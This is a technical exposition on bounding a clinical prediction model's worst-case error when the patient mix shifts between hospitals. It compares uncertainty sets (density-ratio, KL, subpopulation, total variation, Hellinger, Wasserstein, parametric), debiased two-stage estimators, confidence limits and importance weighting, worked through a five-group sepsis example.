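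The KL divergence is one of the *f-divergences*, which have the form E_P[f(w)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL uses f(t) = t log t. For any differentiable f, Gui and colleagues give the worst-case weights in terms of the inverse of f's derivative, and these weights always increase with the risk R. For the chi-squared divergence, where f(t) = (t − 1)², the weights increase linearly with R, except that they are set to zero where they would otherwise be negative.

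A KL ball suits an analyst who expects many moderate changes in the patient mix and cannot set a ceiling on each one. It allows very large density ratios for rare types of patient. A condition that affects 0.1% of the first hospital's patients could affect 3% of the second's, a thirtyfold increase, and if the rest of the mix kept its proportions, the divergence would be only about 0.07. A ceiling of 2 on the density ratio would limit the same condition to 0.2%. The drawback of the KL ball is that few doctors could say whether a divergence of 0.1 is plausible for their hospital.

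### Subpopulations of a minimum size

Li and colleagues use a set that is easier to describe. It contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. Formally, Q is in the set if the source is a mixture

P = sQ + (1 − s)Q′ with s ≥ α,

where Q′ is whatever remains. Since αQ can never exceed P, the density ratio is at most 1/α. The set is therefore the one with density-ratio limits a = 0 and b = 1/α, and the formula for the riskiest share gives s = α. The worst subpopulation consists of the riskiest α of the patients, all with the weight 1/α, and the worst-case risk is their average risk. In finance, this tail average is called the *conditional value-at-risk*.

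It has a dual as well:

worst-case risk = inf over η of ( η + E_P[ max(R − η, 0) ] / α ).

The best η is the risk that separates the riskiest α of patients from the rest. With α = 0.5 in the example, that is group A's 6%. Group B exceeds it by 19 points and group D by 7, so the worst-case risk is

6% + (0.2 × 19% + 0.2 × 7%) / 0.5 = 16.4%.

The ceiling on the density ratio is 2 here, as it was in the set that gave 15.1%. The extra 1.3 points come from dropping the floor of 0.5, which allows targets without groups C and E.

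With α = 0.2, the worst subpopulation is again group B, and the bound is 25%, the same as with no limit. With finer groups, a smaller α could raise the bound further.

Subpopulation sets are a natural choice when the target is part of the source, such as one clinic within a hospital network. They also guarantee that no group making up at least half of the first hospital's patients has a risk above 16.4%. For a separate hospital, the analyst has to argue that its patients resemble some subpopulation of the first hospital's, which is harder to judge.

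Subbaswamy and colleagues adapt the idea to changes in a single process. They take the worst share within each category of the immutable variables, so that the distribution of those variables stays fixed. In the example, suppose again that age is immutable and test ordering may change, and take the worst half of each age group. Among older patients this is group B, at 25%. Among younger ones it is all of group D and a quarter of the untested patients, with an average risk of 9.7%. The bound is

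0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 9.7% = 15.8%,

compared with 17.8% when doctors may test any share of each age group. In the dual for this set, η becomes a function of the immutable variables, so the analyst has to find a separate threshold for each age group.

### Sets that admit new kinds of patient

If the second hospital has even one patient of a kind that never occurs at the first, the density ratio for that kind of patient is infinite and so is the KL divergence, so no finite radius includes that hospital. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that the ball leaves out many relevant distributions when f(t)/t increases without limit, as it does for KL.

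*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022), which uses the KL divergence to find the smallest shift that would make a system's performance unacceptable, treats this restriction as minor because the method mainly deals with the distribution of a performance measure. Even for a new, sixth kind of patient, each diagnosis is either right or wrong, and both outcomes already occur at the first hospital. The argument is sound, but a ball around the distribution of losses also includes targets where the labels have changed. In the example, a radius of 0.1 around the losses gives a bound of 25.7% instead of 13.9%.

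The *total variation distance* can handle new inputs directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two populations' shares, which is the fraction of patients one would have to replace to turn one population into the other. Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case for a radius r:

r × (highest possible loss) + (1 − r) × (average over the riskiest 1 − r of the source).

In words, the worst target drops the safest patients and replaces them with the riskiest conceivable ones. With r = 0.1, half of group E leaves. If the newcomers may be of an unknown kind that the model always misdiagnoses, the bound is

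0.1 × 100% + (10% − 0.1 × 2%) = 19.8%.

If they must come from the existing five groups, the worst case is that they all belong to group B, and the bound is 12.3%. Allowing for a sixth group raises the bound by 7.5 points. The formula requires a loss with a known maximum, so it works for an error rate but may not work for squared error.

Another option is the *Hellinger distance* H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x)),

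with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a bound for any distribution within a distance ρ of the source. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the loss on the source, M its maximum, and κ = ρ²(2 − ρ²). Provided ρ is not too large, the risk is at most

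μ + 2(1 − ρ²)√κ σ + κ ( M − μ − σ²/(M − μ) ).

The analyst needs only these three facts about the loss and can treat the model as a black box. The quantity κ is the largest share of the target that can consist of inputs absent from the source, which is 4.4% for ρ = 0.15.

Weber and colleagues apply the bound to the loss on each labelled case, so it covers changes in labels as well as inputs. For the sepsis model, μ is 0.1, σ² is 0.09 and M is 1, so ρ = 0.15 gives a bound of 25.9%. That bound is much too cautious under covariate shift. The formula works for any bounded quantity, so the analyst can apply it to the conditional risk, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8.4 points. At the same radius, the bound is then 17.4% if the second hospital may have a new kind of patient that the model always misdiagnoses (M is 100%), and 13.9% if it has only the five known groups (M is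 25%).

This approach is attractive mainly because it scales. Weber and colleagues obtained informative bounds for a large image classifier on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 object classes. They also drew 100,000 random changes in the mix of labels for a smaller image dataset and a set of Yelp reviews. The actual errors stayed within the bounds, usually by a clear margin, as expected when few random targets come near the worst case.

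### Wasserstein sets and the smoothness they require

The distances so far ignore how similar two inputs are. Replacing a patient aged 60 with one aged 61 counts as much as replacing them with a newborn. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for similarity by measuring the smallest average change in patients' inputs, on some scale, that would turn one population into the other. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include populations with inputs that the source lacks, as long as those inputs are close to ones it has.

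To use it in the example, we need a scale. Suppose a severity score places the groups one step apart in the order E, C, A, D, B, so that the error rates along it are 2%, 4%, 6%, 13% and 25%. If the risk changes by at most L for each step, moving patients an average of r steps can raise it by at most L × r. The steepest step is the 12 points between D and B, so a radius of 0.3 steps gives a bound of

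10% + 12% × 0.3 = 13.6%.

The exact worst case with these five groups is slightly lower, at 13.35%. It moves all of group D, then a quarter of group A, into group B. The bound of 13.6% also covers a more severe sixth group one step beyond B, but only if the model's error rate there is no more than 37%. The first hospital's data cannot confirm that, so the analyst has to assume it.

This smoothness assumption is the main difficulty. A 0/1 loss has no limit L, because it can jump from 0 to 1 when an input changes slightly. Methods based on the Wasserstein distance usually require both a smooth loss and a smooth model. Weber and colleagues point out that even computing how steep a common type of neural network can be is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In their experiments on simulated data, two earlier Wasserstein bounds became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger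 bound hardly changed.

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that, for suitable losses, many of these worst-case problems reduce to convex programs of finite size, which standard software can solve. In its own numerical test, the 2016 work on Wasserstein distance found that this distance gave more realistic worst-case distributions than an f-divergence did. How realistic they are depends on the distance chosen, though, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two medical records that differ in age, blood pressure and a missing test.

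One way around this is to measure the distance between distributions of a single score. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this to find a threshold that a new case's score will stay below with high probability. The method requires a known limit on the distance between the distributions of calibration and target scores. Using it to bound average loss would come close to assuming the answer, because if the score is the loss itself, a limit of 4 points on the Wasserstein distance already implies that the average loss rises by no more than 4 points.

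### Shifts described by a few parameters

Sometimes the analyst knows what kind of change to expect, such as a hospital ordering more tests. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes such a change with a parameter δ. For a test order, δ is added to the log odds of testing, where the odds are the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test. The uncertainty set contains every distribution in which δ stays within a chosen range and the rest of the source distribution stays the same. The method also covers other common distributions. For example, δ can shift the mean of a normally distributed variable such as age.

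In the example, half of the older patients and a third of the younger ones have a test, so the odds are 1 and 1/2. Suppose the second hospital has the same ages and its odds of testing are at most double. In the worst case it tests two thirds of its older patients and half of its younger ones, with a risk of

0.4 × 18.7% + 0.6 × 8% = 12.3%.

With many parameters, the worst δ is hard to find, because the loss can have several peaks and no convenient dual exists. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the source:

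E_δ[loss] ≈ E_P[loss] + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g and H are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at δ = 0. Both can be written in terms of covariances between the loss and the variable that shifts, so the analyst can estimate them from source data without computing density ratios. Efficient algorithms can then find the largest value of the quadratic over all δ within a given distance of zero.

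The approximation is good for small shifts. In the example, when the odds of testing double, it gives 12.35% and the exact figure is 12.27%. When the odds rise twentyfold, it gives 21.7%, but the exact figure is 16.9%, and even testing everyone gives 17.8%. In other cases the approximation could be too low, so it isn't a guaranteed upper bound unless the analyst adds an allowance for its error.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a model that classifies gender in computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Over 100 simulations, it found shifts that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with reweighted data found milder shifts, under which the true accuracy was 88.9% but the estimate was 82.1%. The reweighted search seems to have selected shifts where the estimate was noisy. It also took about 200 times as long.

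They argue that subpopulation sets can contain absurd targets. In one of their simulations, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If disease status is fixed and testing may change, then in the worst 20% subpopulation doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. With a parametric set, the analyst can limit how differently testing rates change for sick and healthy patients. But the analyst must get the form of the change right, and they warn that a set that misses an important real change can create false confidence.

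### What each bound assumes about the second hospital

The table sets out what the analyst has to assume for each bound, with covariate shift throughout. The mixes are in per cent.

| Limit on the shift | Assumption about the second hospital | Worst mix of A, B, C, D, E | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio from 0.5 to 2 | Every group is between half and twice as common | 10, 40, 10, 30, 10 | 15.1% |
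| KL radius 0.1 | The log density ratio averages at most 0.1 over its patients | 15, 38, 14, 21, 12 | 13.9% |
| KL radius 0.895 | The log density ratio averages at most 0.895 | 4, 80, 3, 11, 2 | 22% |
| Subpopulation, α = 0.5 | Its patients resemble at least half of the first hospital's | 20, 40, 0, 40, 0 | 16.4% |
| Subpopulation, α = 0.2 | Its patients resemble at least a fifth of the first hospital's | 0, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 25% |
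| Total variation 0.1, known groups | At most a tenth of the mix differs | 20, 30, 20, 20, 10 | 12.3% |
| Total variation 0.1, new groups allowed | At most a tenth differs, possibly through a new kind of patient | 20, 20, 20, 20, 10 and 10 new | 19.8% |
| Odds of testing at most doubled | Ages are the same, and only test ordering changes | 13, 27, 15, 30, 15 | 12.3% |

The KL bound of 13.9% is lower than the density-ratio bound of 15.1% because a radius of 0.1 happens to be a stricter limit in the worst direction, not because the method is better. In another direction this radius is looser, since it allows a group to shrink to about a quarter of its original share.

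Converting one kind of limit into another usually gives a looser bound. If the density ratio never exceeds 2, the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is at most log 2, or about 0.69. But the worst-case error over a KL ball of that radius is 20.6%, compared with 16.4% under the original limit. An analyst who knows a ceiling on the density ratio should therefore use it directly.

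A second hospital with no group E patients and equal numbers from the other four groups would have a risk of 12%. Its population is a subpopulation of the first hospital's with a share of 80%, so both subpopulation sets contain it, as does the larger KL ball. It is outside the density-ratio set because its density ratio falls below the floor of 0.5, outside the smaller KL ball because its KL divergence is 0.22, and outside both total variation sets because its total variation distance is 0.2. It is also outside the test-ordering set, because half of its patients are older, compared with 40% at the first hospital. Every bound in the table is still above 12%, but only the sets that contain this hospital guarantee that. If patients from group B had replaced all the missing patients, the risk would have been 14.6%, above three of the bounds.

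## Estimating the worst case from a finite sample

The bounds in the previous section used each group's exact error rate, but real calibration data contain only a loss of 0 or 1 for each patient. The analyst has to replace R(x) with something else, and the obvious candidate is the loss itself.

### What goes wrong with raw losses

This substitution does not bias an ordinary average, because the average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average risk. The same is true of a weighted average if the analyst fixes the weights in advance. In the worst-case calculation, however, the weights depend on the observed losses, and the largest weights go to patients with a loss of 1. Many of those patients had a low risk and were unlucky. For example, the model misdiagnoses 2% of group E, the safest group, and the calculation weights those patients as heavily as the misdiagnosed patients in group B.

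When the density ratio is limited to between 0.5 and 2, the bound is half the average loss of all patients, which is 10%, plus half the average loss of the riskiest third. The riskiest third by true risk has an average loss of 20.2%, which gives a bound of 15.1%. If patients are ranked by raw loss instead, the riskiest third consists of the 10% whom the model misdiagnosed and another 23.3% whom it diagnosed correctly. Their average loss is 30%, so the estimated bound is 20%. With a KL radius of 0.895, using raw losses raises the bound from 22% to about 65%, because the KL ball then contains a target population where misdiagnosed patients are 6.5 times as common as in the source.

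For a 0/1 loss, these inflated figures depend only on the overall error rate. A model with a 10% error rate in every group would also get 20% and 65%, even though no change in the patient mix could raise its error rate.

More data do not help. Gui and colleagues prove this with a model whose conditional risk is 1/2 for every input. Whatever the limits a and b on the density ratio, the true worst-case excess risk is zero, since reweighting identical numbers cannot change their average. Yet the estimate from n raw losses is at least

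min(1 − a, b − 1) / 16

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−n/24).

The proof is short. Let p be the share of losses equal to 1. The worst-case weights take just two values, c₁ for patients with a loss of 1 and c₀ for the rest, so the estimated excess risk is c₁p − p, or (c₁ − 1)p. The weights must average 1:

c₀(1 − p) + c₁p = 1, which rearranges to c₁ − 1 = (c₁ − c₀)(1 − p).

Substituting this gives

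estimated excess = (c₁ − c₀) p(1 − p).

At least one of the two weights must be at its limit, because otherwise the calculation could move more weight onto the losses of 1. Since c₀ is at most 1 and c₁ is at least 1, the gap between them is at least min(1 − a, b − 1). The losses behave like tosses of a fair coin, so by the Chernoff bound, p lies between 1/4 and 3/4 with the stated probability. Both p and 1 − p are then at least 1/4, so their product is at least 1/16.

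This lower limit does not shrink as n grows. For weight limits of 0.5 and 2, it is about 3 percentage points, and the actual error is much larger. If half of the losses equal 1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the estimate converges to 75% for a model whose risk is 50% on every patient mix. Gui and colleagues use this example to argue for an isotonic constraint, which the next section covers.

### A valid bound for a larger set

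The 20% figure is still a correct bound, but it covers changes in labels as well as inputs, like the ball around the distribution of losses in the previous section. The calculation takes the worst case over density ratios w(x, y) instead of w(x). This larger set includes every covariate-shift target, so its worst case cannot be lower.

The larger set includes some realistic hospitals. Suppose the second hospital has the same patient mix as the first, but the model errs twice as often in every group, so its risk is 20%. In group B, wrong diagnoses are twice as common as at the first hospital, and correct ones fall from 75% to 50%, a ratio of 0.67. Both ratios are within the limits, as are those for the other groups, so the set includes this hospital. An analyst who distrusts the covariate shift assumption may well want the 20% figure. For one who accepts it, the bound is five points looser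 in order to protect against changes that the assumption excludes, and with the larger KL ball it is more than forty points looser.

Gui and colleagues put raw losses into the KL problem for the method they compare with their own, so some of the looseness they report for that method may come from label noise rather than from the KL ball.

### The two-stage estimator

A better substitute for R(x) is a prediction of the loss, learned from patients with similar records. Li and colleagues use this idea to estimate the loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. They adapted the estimator from *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which estimates the effect of a treatment on the subpopulation where it works least well. Z again stands for the attributes whose distribution may change, which under covariate shift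 are all the inputs. The steps are as follows.

1. Divide the calibration data at random into K equal parts, called folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, regress the loss on Z. Any method that minimises squared error will do, including random forests and neural networks. Call the fitted function m(z).
3. On the same folds, find the threshold q that a share α of the predictions exceed. This step needs no labels, so cheap unlabelled records from the source can improve it. Patients with m(z) ≥ q form the estimated worst subpopulation.
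4. On the fold set aside, compute the tail average of the predictions, using the dual formula for subpopulation sets.
5. On that same fold, add a correction, which is the average of τ(z) × (loss − m(z)). Here τ(z) is 1/α inside the estimated worst subpopulation and 0 outside it.
6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

The same estimator also works when the density ratio has lower and upper limits, because the bound is then *a* times the source risk plus (1 − *a*) times a tail average, where *a* is the lower limit. For limits of 0.5 and 2, the analyst sets α to one third.

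The tail average in step 4 is the average predicted loss of the selected patients. The correction in step 5 is the average amount by which their actual losses exceed their predicted losses. The sum is therefore the average actual loss of the selected patients, apart from small sampling differences, so the predictions affect the estimate only by determining which patients are selected.

Suppose α is 0.5, so that the true worst case is 16.4%. Many machine learning methods shrink their predictions towards the average to reduce noise (regularisation). If a method shrinks them halfway, it predicts 8%, 17.5%, 7%, 11.5% and 6% for groups A to E. The tail average of these predictions is only 13.2%. But the groups are still in the right order, so the method selects the right patients. Their actual losses exceed the predictions by 3.2 points on average, and adding this difference gives a corrected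 estimate of 16.4%.

The folds are necessary because a flexible regression can memorise the losses it was trained on. The actual and predicted losses for those patients would then be equal, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the raw-loss figure of 20%.

### A poor regression understates the worst case

The table shows what several regressions would give in the five-group example with α = 0.5, a very large sample, and ties broken at random.

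| Predicted loss for each patient | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The true risk of the patient's group | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| The same, shrunk halfway to the average | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| The true risks, but with A and D interchanged | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| The average for the patient's age group | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| The loss of one other patient from the same group | 20% | 10.8% |

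In the last row, the regression is far too flexible and predicts either 0 or 1 for everyone. Within a group, chance alone determines which. Before the correction, the regression gives the same inflated estimate as the raw losses. The correction lowers that estimate to barely above the source risk, because the regression has selected patients almost at random.

No figure in the last column can exceed 16.4%, because each is the actual risk of some half of the patients and 16.4% is the risk of the worst half. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves the corresponding inequality for the people who benefit least from a treatment. A poor regression makes that group look better off than it is. Kallus counts this as a strength, because the quantity being estimated is already an upper limit on the effect for the worst-affected individuals, and an overestimate of it is still an upper limit. For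 a hospital that wants an upper limit on a model's risk, the same error is unsafe because it makes the risk look lower than it is.

So the corrected estimate is better evidence against a model than for it. If it is 25% on a large sample, then some half of the patients has a risk of about 25%. If it is 12%, either the model is robust or the regression failed to identify the patients on whom the model does badly. The raw-loss figure errs on the high side, so the worst case lies between the two. In the example, an analyst who could separate patients only by age would know that the worst case is between 13.7% and 20%.

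### How accurate the regression must be

The correction ensures that small errors in the regression have little effect on the estimate, so the regression does not have to be perfect. This property is called *Neyman orthogonality*, after Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1959. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2016) made it the basis of a general method for using machine learning inside statistical estimates. A *nuisance* is a quantity, such as the conditional risk here, that the analyst must estimate only in order to estimate something else. An estimate is Neyman orthogonal if its derivative with respect to every nuisance is zero at the true values.

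We can check this for the two-stage estimator by changing the predictions from R(z) to R(z) + εg(z), where ε is small and g is any function. The tail average changes by about ε E[τ(z)g(z)], because τ(z) is 1/α for the selected patients and 0 for the rest. The correction subtracts the predictions with the same weights, so it changes by −ε E[τ(z)g(z)] and the two changes cancel. Small changes in τ have no first-order effect either, since τ multiplies loss − R(z), which averages zero at every z.

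The remaining error comes from selecting the wrong patients. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the regression can misplace only patients whose risk is within about 2ε of the threshold. Unless patients cluster there, their number is proportional to ε, and swapping two of them changes the total by an amount also proportional to ε. The overall error is therefore on the order of ε²/α, so halving the regression error cuts the overall error to a quarter.

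Sampling error in an ordinary average falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many patients. For the regression to add only negligible error to this, ε² must fall faster than n^(−1/2), which means ε must fall faster than n^(−1/4). Kallus proves that this rate is enough for treatment effects. Li and colleagues assume the stricter rate of n^(−1/3), at which halving the regression error takes eight times as many patients. They show that, in large samples, the estimate is normally distributed around the true worst case and converges as fast as an ordinary average.

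Even these slow rates are hard to achieve when Z has many attributes. By a standard result, the best achievable rate for a function of d attributes with s derivatives is about n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is faster than n^(−1/3) only if s is greater than d. That is plausible with two or three attributes. But the sepsis data that Subbaswamy and colleagues used had 17 features, and few analysts could defend assuming that the conditional risk has more than 17 derivatives. The regression may still do well if the risk depends on only a few of the features, but the analyst cannot assume that it does.

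The theorem also assumes that the risks are spread smoothly around the threshold, with no large group of patients exactly on it. The example violates this assumption at α = 0.5, because a fifth of the patients have a risk of exactly 6%. To break such ties, Subbaswamy and colleagues add a small random number to each prediction. They prove that the resulting bias cannot exceed the largest number added, which was 0.00001 in their sepsis analysis.

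Li and colleagues also give guarantees for finite samples. With losses between 0 and B, the error on one fold is at most

(CB/α) × ( √r + √(K log(2/δ)/n) ) + (2/α) × D

with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Here r measures how complex the regression method is, D is the distance between the true conditional risk and the closest function that the method could fit, and C is an unspecified constant. For neural networks r is too large to be useful, so a second theorem replaces it with a term that depends on the regression's squared error on the held-out fold. The price is another term, which falls only as n^(−1/4). With α = 0.5, five folds, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, that term comes to about 99 percentage points if C is 1. These theorems show that the estimator converges under weak conditions. They do not give a hospital a usable margin of error, and in any case nobody knows D.

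Every error term above contains a factor of 1/α, so a regression that is good enough for the worst half of the patients may be useless for the worst hundredth. The sampling error grows more slowly as α shrinks. Its variance formula contains 1/α², but the quantities in it are zero for everyone outside the worst subpopulation, so the standard error grows roughly as 1/√α, as one would expect from a sample of αn patients.

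### A dispute about the threshold

Subbaswamy and colleagues had earlier proposed a very similar estimator, but Li and colleagues argue that it is not debiased. Li and colleagues minimise over η, the threshold in the dual formula, on the held-out fold. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead estimate η on the other folds and plug it in, which makes it an additional nuisance parameter. Li and colleagues object that the estimator would then need a further correction for errors in η. They consider both the proof of orthogonality and the resulting theorem wrong. For example, they point out that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of an optimised quantity, although the formula no longer contains an optimisation.

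They seem to be right about the citation, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The derivative of the plugged-in formula with respect to η is

1 − (share of patients with risk above η) / α,

which is zero at the true threshold, because a share α of the patients lies above it. No further correction is needed, since the true threshold already minimises the dual. The appendix by Subbaswamy and colleagues contains this cancellation, in a more general form where the threshold varies with the immutable variables.

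The five-group example shows how little the threshold matters. The true η is 6%. With 5% or 7% instead, the formula gives 16.6%, so an error of one point in the threshold raises the figure by 0.2 points. When the conditional risk is right, an error in η can never lower it, because the dual takes a minimum over η. (The effect would be smaller still for slight errors if the risks varied smoothly instead of falling into five groups.)

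Later work on related problems also supports Subbaswamy and colleagues on this point. Kallus treats the threshold as a separate nuisance and proves orthogonality to all the nuisances jointly. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which learns sequential decision rules when hidden factors may distort the data, uses a corrected tail average whose error is quadratic in the error of the estimated quantile. For a hospital, the accuracy of the regression matters far more than the choice between these two estimators.

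### From an estimate to an upper limit

Even with an excellent regression, an estimate of the worst case is too low about half the time. A hospital that wants an upper bound needs an upper confidence limit, which falls below the true worst case in only, say, 5% of calibration samples.

Li and colleagues estimate the variance for this purpose as

σ² = Var( max(m(z) − q, 0) ) / α² + Var( τ(z) × (loss − m(z)) ),

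and the standard error is σ/√n. The first term reflects which patients happen to be in the sample and the second reflects chance in their outcomes. In the example with α = 0.5 and 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and the second term accounts for over nine tenths of the variance. Li and colleagues give a two-sided interval, but a ceiling needs only its upper side. For 95% confidence, the limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 19.2%.

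Often the analyst has separate estimates of the two parts of the bound, the source risk and the worst-case excess risk. The source risk may come from a larger dataset, for instance. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance that the stated ceiling is too low. The analyst can divide this between the parts:

P(the sum is too low) ≤ P(the source limit is too low) + P(the excess limit is too low).

This *union bound* holds even if both limits come from the same patients, because the sum can be too low only if at least one of its parts is too low. With a 2.5% failure probability for each part, the source risk is at most 10% + 1.96 × 0.95 = 11.9%, and the excess risk is at most 6.4% + 1.96 × 0.94 = 8.2%. The ceiling is their sum, 20.1%, which is about one percentage point higher than from the single calculation. Kallus uses the same method to combine one-sided limits and notes that the result may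 be more cautious than necessary. An equal split is sensible when the two standard errors are similar. When they differ, giving more of the total failure probability to the noisier part lowers the ceiling slightly.

If the analyst tries several values of α, or several models, and chooses among them based on the results, they must divide the failure probability further, among all the candidates. With ten candidates and a total failure probability of 5%, each limit may fail only 0.5% of the time, so the analyst must add 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.645.

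An analyst who does not trust the regression can use the raw losses instead. With α = 0.5, the bound is then twice the overall error rate, as long as that rate is below one half. The analyst therefore only has to estimate one proportion, and doubling an upper limit on it gives an upper limit on the bound. The table compares the options, assuming that each estimate equals the quantity it estimates.

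| 95% upper limit on the worst case, α = 0.5 | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage estimate, one calculation | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| Two-stage estimate, failure probability split equally | 20.1% | 17.6% |
| Raw losses | 23.1% | 21.0% |

With 1,000 patients, the regression lowers the limit by about four points at most. This improvement is modest and relies on an assumption that is hard to check, so a hospital with little data might reasonably prefer the raw-loss limit, which also covers some conditional shifts. More data strengthens the case for the regression, because the raw-loss limit can never fall below 20%.

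The 95% covers only the luck of the calibration sample, not the chance that the uncertainty set is wrong.

### Rare patients with large weights

Confidence limits are least reliable where the density ratio can be large. The previous section mentioned a condition that affects 0.1% of the first hospital's patients and could affect 3% of the second's. At 3%, each patient with the condition would have a weight of 30. In a sample of 1,000, one misdiagnosis among them would add 30/1,000, or 3 percentage points, to the weighted average loss. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no such patient. The standard error would then not account for them, since it is calculated only from the variation among patients in the sample.

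This problem can become extreme with KL balls. If the weights are uncapped and the radius is large enough, the worst case in a sample can put all the weight on a single case. In a sample of n cases, that target has a divergence of log n, or about 6.2 for 500 cases. Gui and colleagues tried radii of up to 6 in simulations with 500 cases. They capped every weight at 100 in all their experiments, and they prove that a sufficiently high cap doesn't change the true worst case under their isotonic constraint. But a cap of 100 still lets one case have a lot of influence. In their wine experiment, which used 1,900 cases for this step, a single case at the cap would have made up about 5% of the target.

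Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that regularisation can smooth over small regions with high losses, so that the estimate understates the worst case for small subpopulations unless the dataset is large. Jeong and Namkoong therefore advise analysts to consider the amount of data when choosing α.

Estimating the risk in a small subpopulation takes a large sample. Suppose the worst 1% of patients have a risk of 50%, and the analyst somehow knows who they are. Estimating their risk with a standard error of 3 percentage points requires about 280 of them, and so a random sample of about 28,000 patients. If the analyst has to find them with a regression, the sample must be even larger.

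The first hospital can reduce this uncertainty by choosing which extra records to label. Labelling 300 more patients with the rare condition would reduce the standard error of that group's error rate to about 3 points. Under covariate shift, selecting patients by their inputs leaves R(x) unchanged. But it distorts the overall average, so the analyst would still have to estimate the source risk from a random sample or reweight the patients with the rare condition to their original share.

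## Using unlabelled target data to tighten the bound

The bounds so far use no records from the second hospital. If that hospital can supply records without diagnoses, the analyst can see what kinds of patients it treats, which is the only missing part of the calculation under covariate shift.

### Importance weighting

In the five-group example, the analyst can simply count. Suppose that 1,000 records from the second hospital include 120 patients from group A, 160 from B, 200 from C, 240 from D and 280 from E. The first hospital has 200 from each group per 1,000, so the density ratios are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. The target risk is

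0.2 × (0.6 × 6% + 0.8 × 25% + 1 × 4% + 1.2 × 13% + 1.4 × 2%) = 9.2%.

This method is called *importance weighting*, which *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. It doesn't require the groups' error rates. The analyst can multiply each calibration patient's loss by that patient's weight and average the results. If the weights are right, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, even with raw losses, because the weights don't depend on the losses.

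Whole medical records are too varied to count, so analysts usually train a classifier instead. They pool n source records with m target records, label each with its hospital, and train a model to predict the hospital from the record. If p(x) is the predicted probability that record x comes from the target, Bayes' rule gives

p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ≈ (m/n) × w(x).

The estimated density ratio, w0(x), is therefore the classifier's odds multiplied by n/m. With 1,000 records from each hospital, group A has 120 target patients and 200 source patients, so its odds are 0.6. Gui and colleagues use logistic regression as the classifier, so the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs.

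*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) reviews several other methods that estimate the ratio without a classifier, including one that fits it by least squares. Another, telescoping estimation, is for populations too far apart to compare in one step. It estimates the ratios between successive populations in a chain of intermediates and multiplies them.

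Importance weighting is enough if covariate shift holds, every kind of target patient occurs in the source, w0 is accurate, and the weights are not too uneven. The analyst then needs only a confidence limit for a weighted average, not an uncertainty set. The effective sample size, n / E_P[w²], roughly indicates how precise that average is. With the weights above, 1,000 calibration patients give an effective sample size of about 926. If group B made up 80% of the target and the other groups 5% each, it would be about 308.

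Weighting matters more for evaluation than for training. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* explains that a correctly specified model can learn the best predictor from unweighted source data, because the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations. But an unbiased estimate of the target risk generally requires the weights.

### How errors in the ratio bias the estimate

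Enabe and Provasi split the error of the weighted estimate into two parts. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the calibration data grow. The other is a bias of

E_P[ (w(x) − w0(x)) R(x) ],

which does not. Suppose the classifier gives the weights above, but group B is really twice as common at the second hospital as at the first, and the other groups are three quarters as common. The true risk is

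0.4 × 25% + 0.15 × (6% + 4% + 13% + 2%) = 13.75%.

The weighted estimate stays at 9.2% however many calibration patients there are.

Enabe and Provasi also show that the bias is at most the largest possible loss multiplied by the average of |w − w0|. Here that average is 0.54, so the limit is 54 percentage points, while the actual bias is 4.55. The limit is loose because it is calculated as if every loss were the largest possible and as if overestimates and underestimates of the ratio did not cancel out.

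Errors in w0 do little harm when they are unrelated to the loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) tested a kernel estimate of the ratio, which smooths over nearby cases, with five input variables. The estimate's average absolute error was 0.69, but this changed the prediction intervals' coverage by only about 0.003, because most of the error was in directions that did not affect the model's scores. However, the largest estimated weight was 36, and to guarantee coverage with weights that large, the method needed a safety margin of 20 percentage points, twice the intervals' intended miss rate of 10%.

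An analyst can make the weights less extreme, but this adds some bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the example, using a power of one half and rescaling the weights to average 1 moves the estimate from 9.2% to 9.6%, closer to the unweighted 10%.

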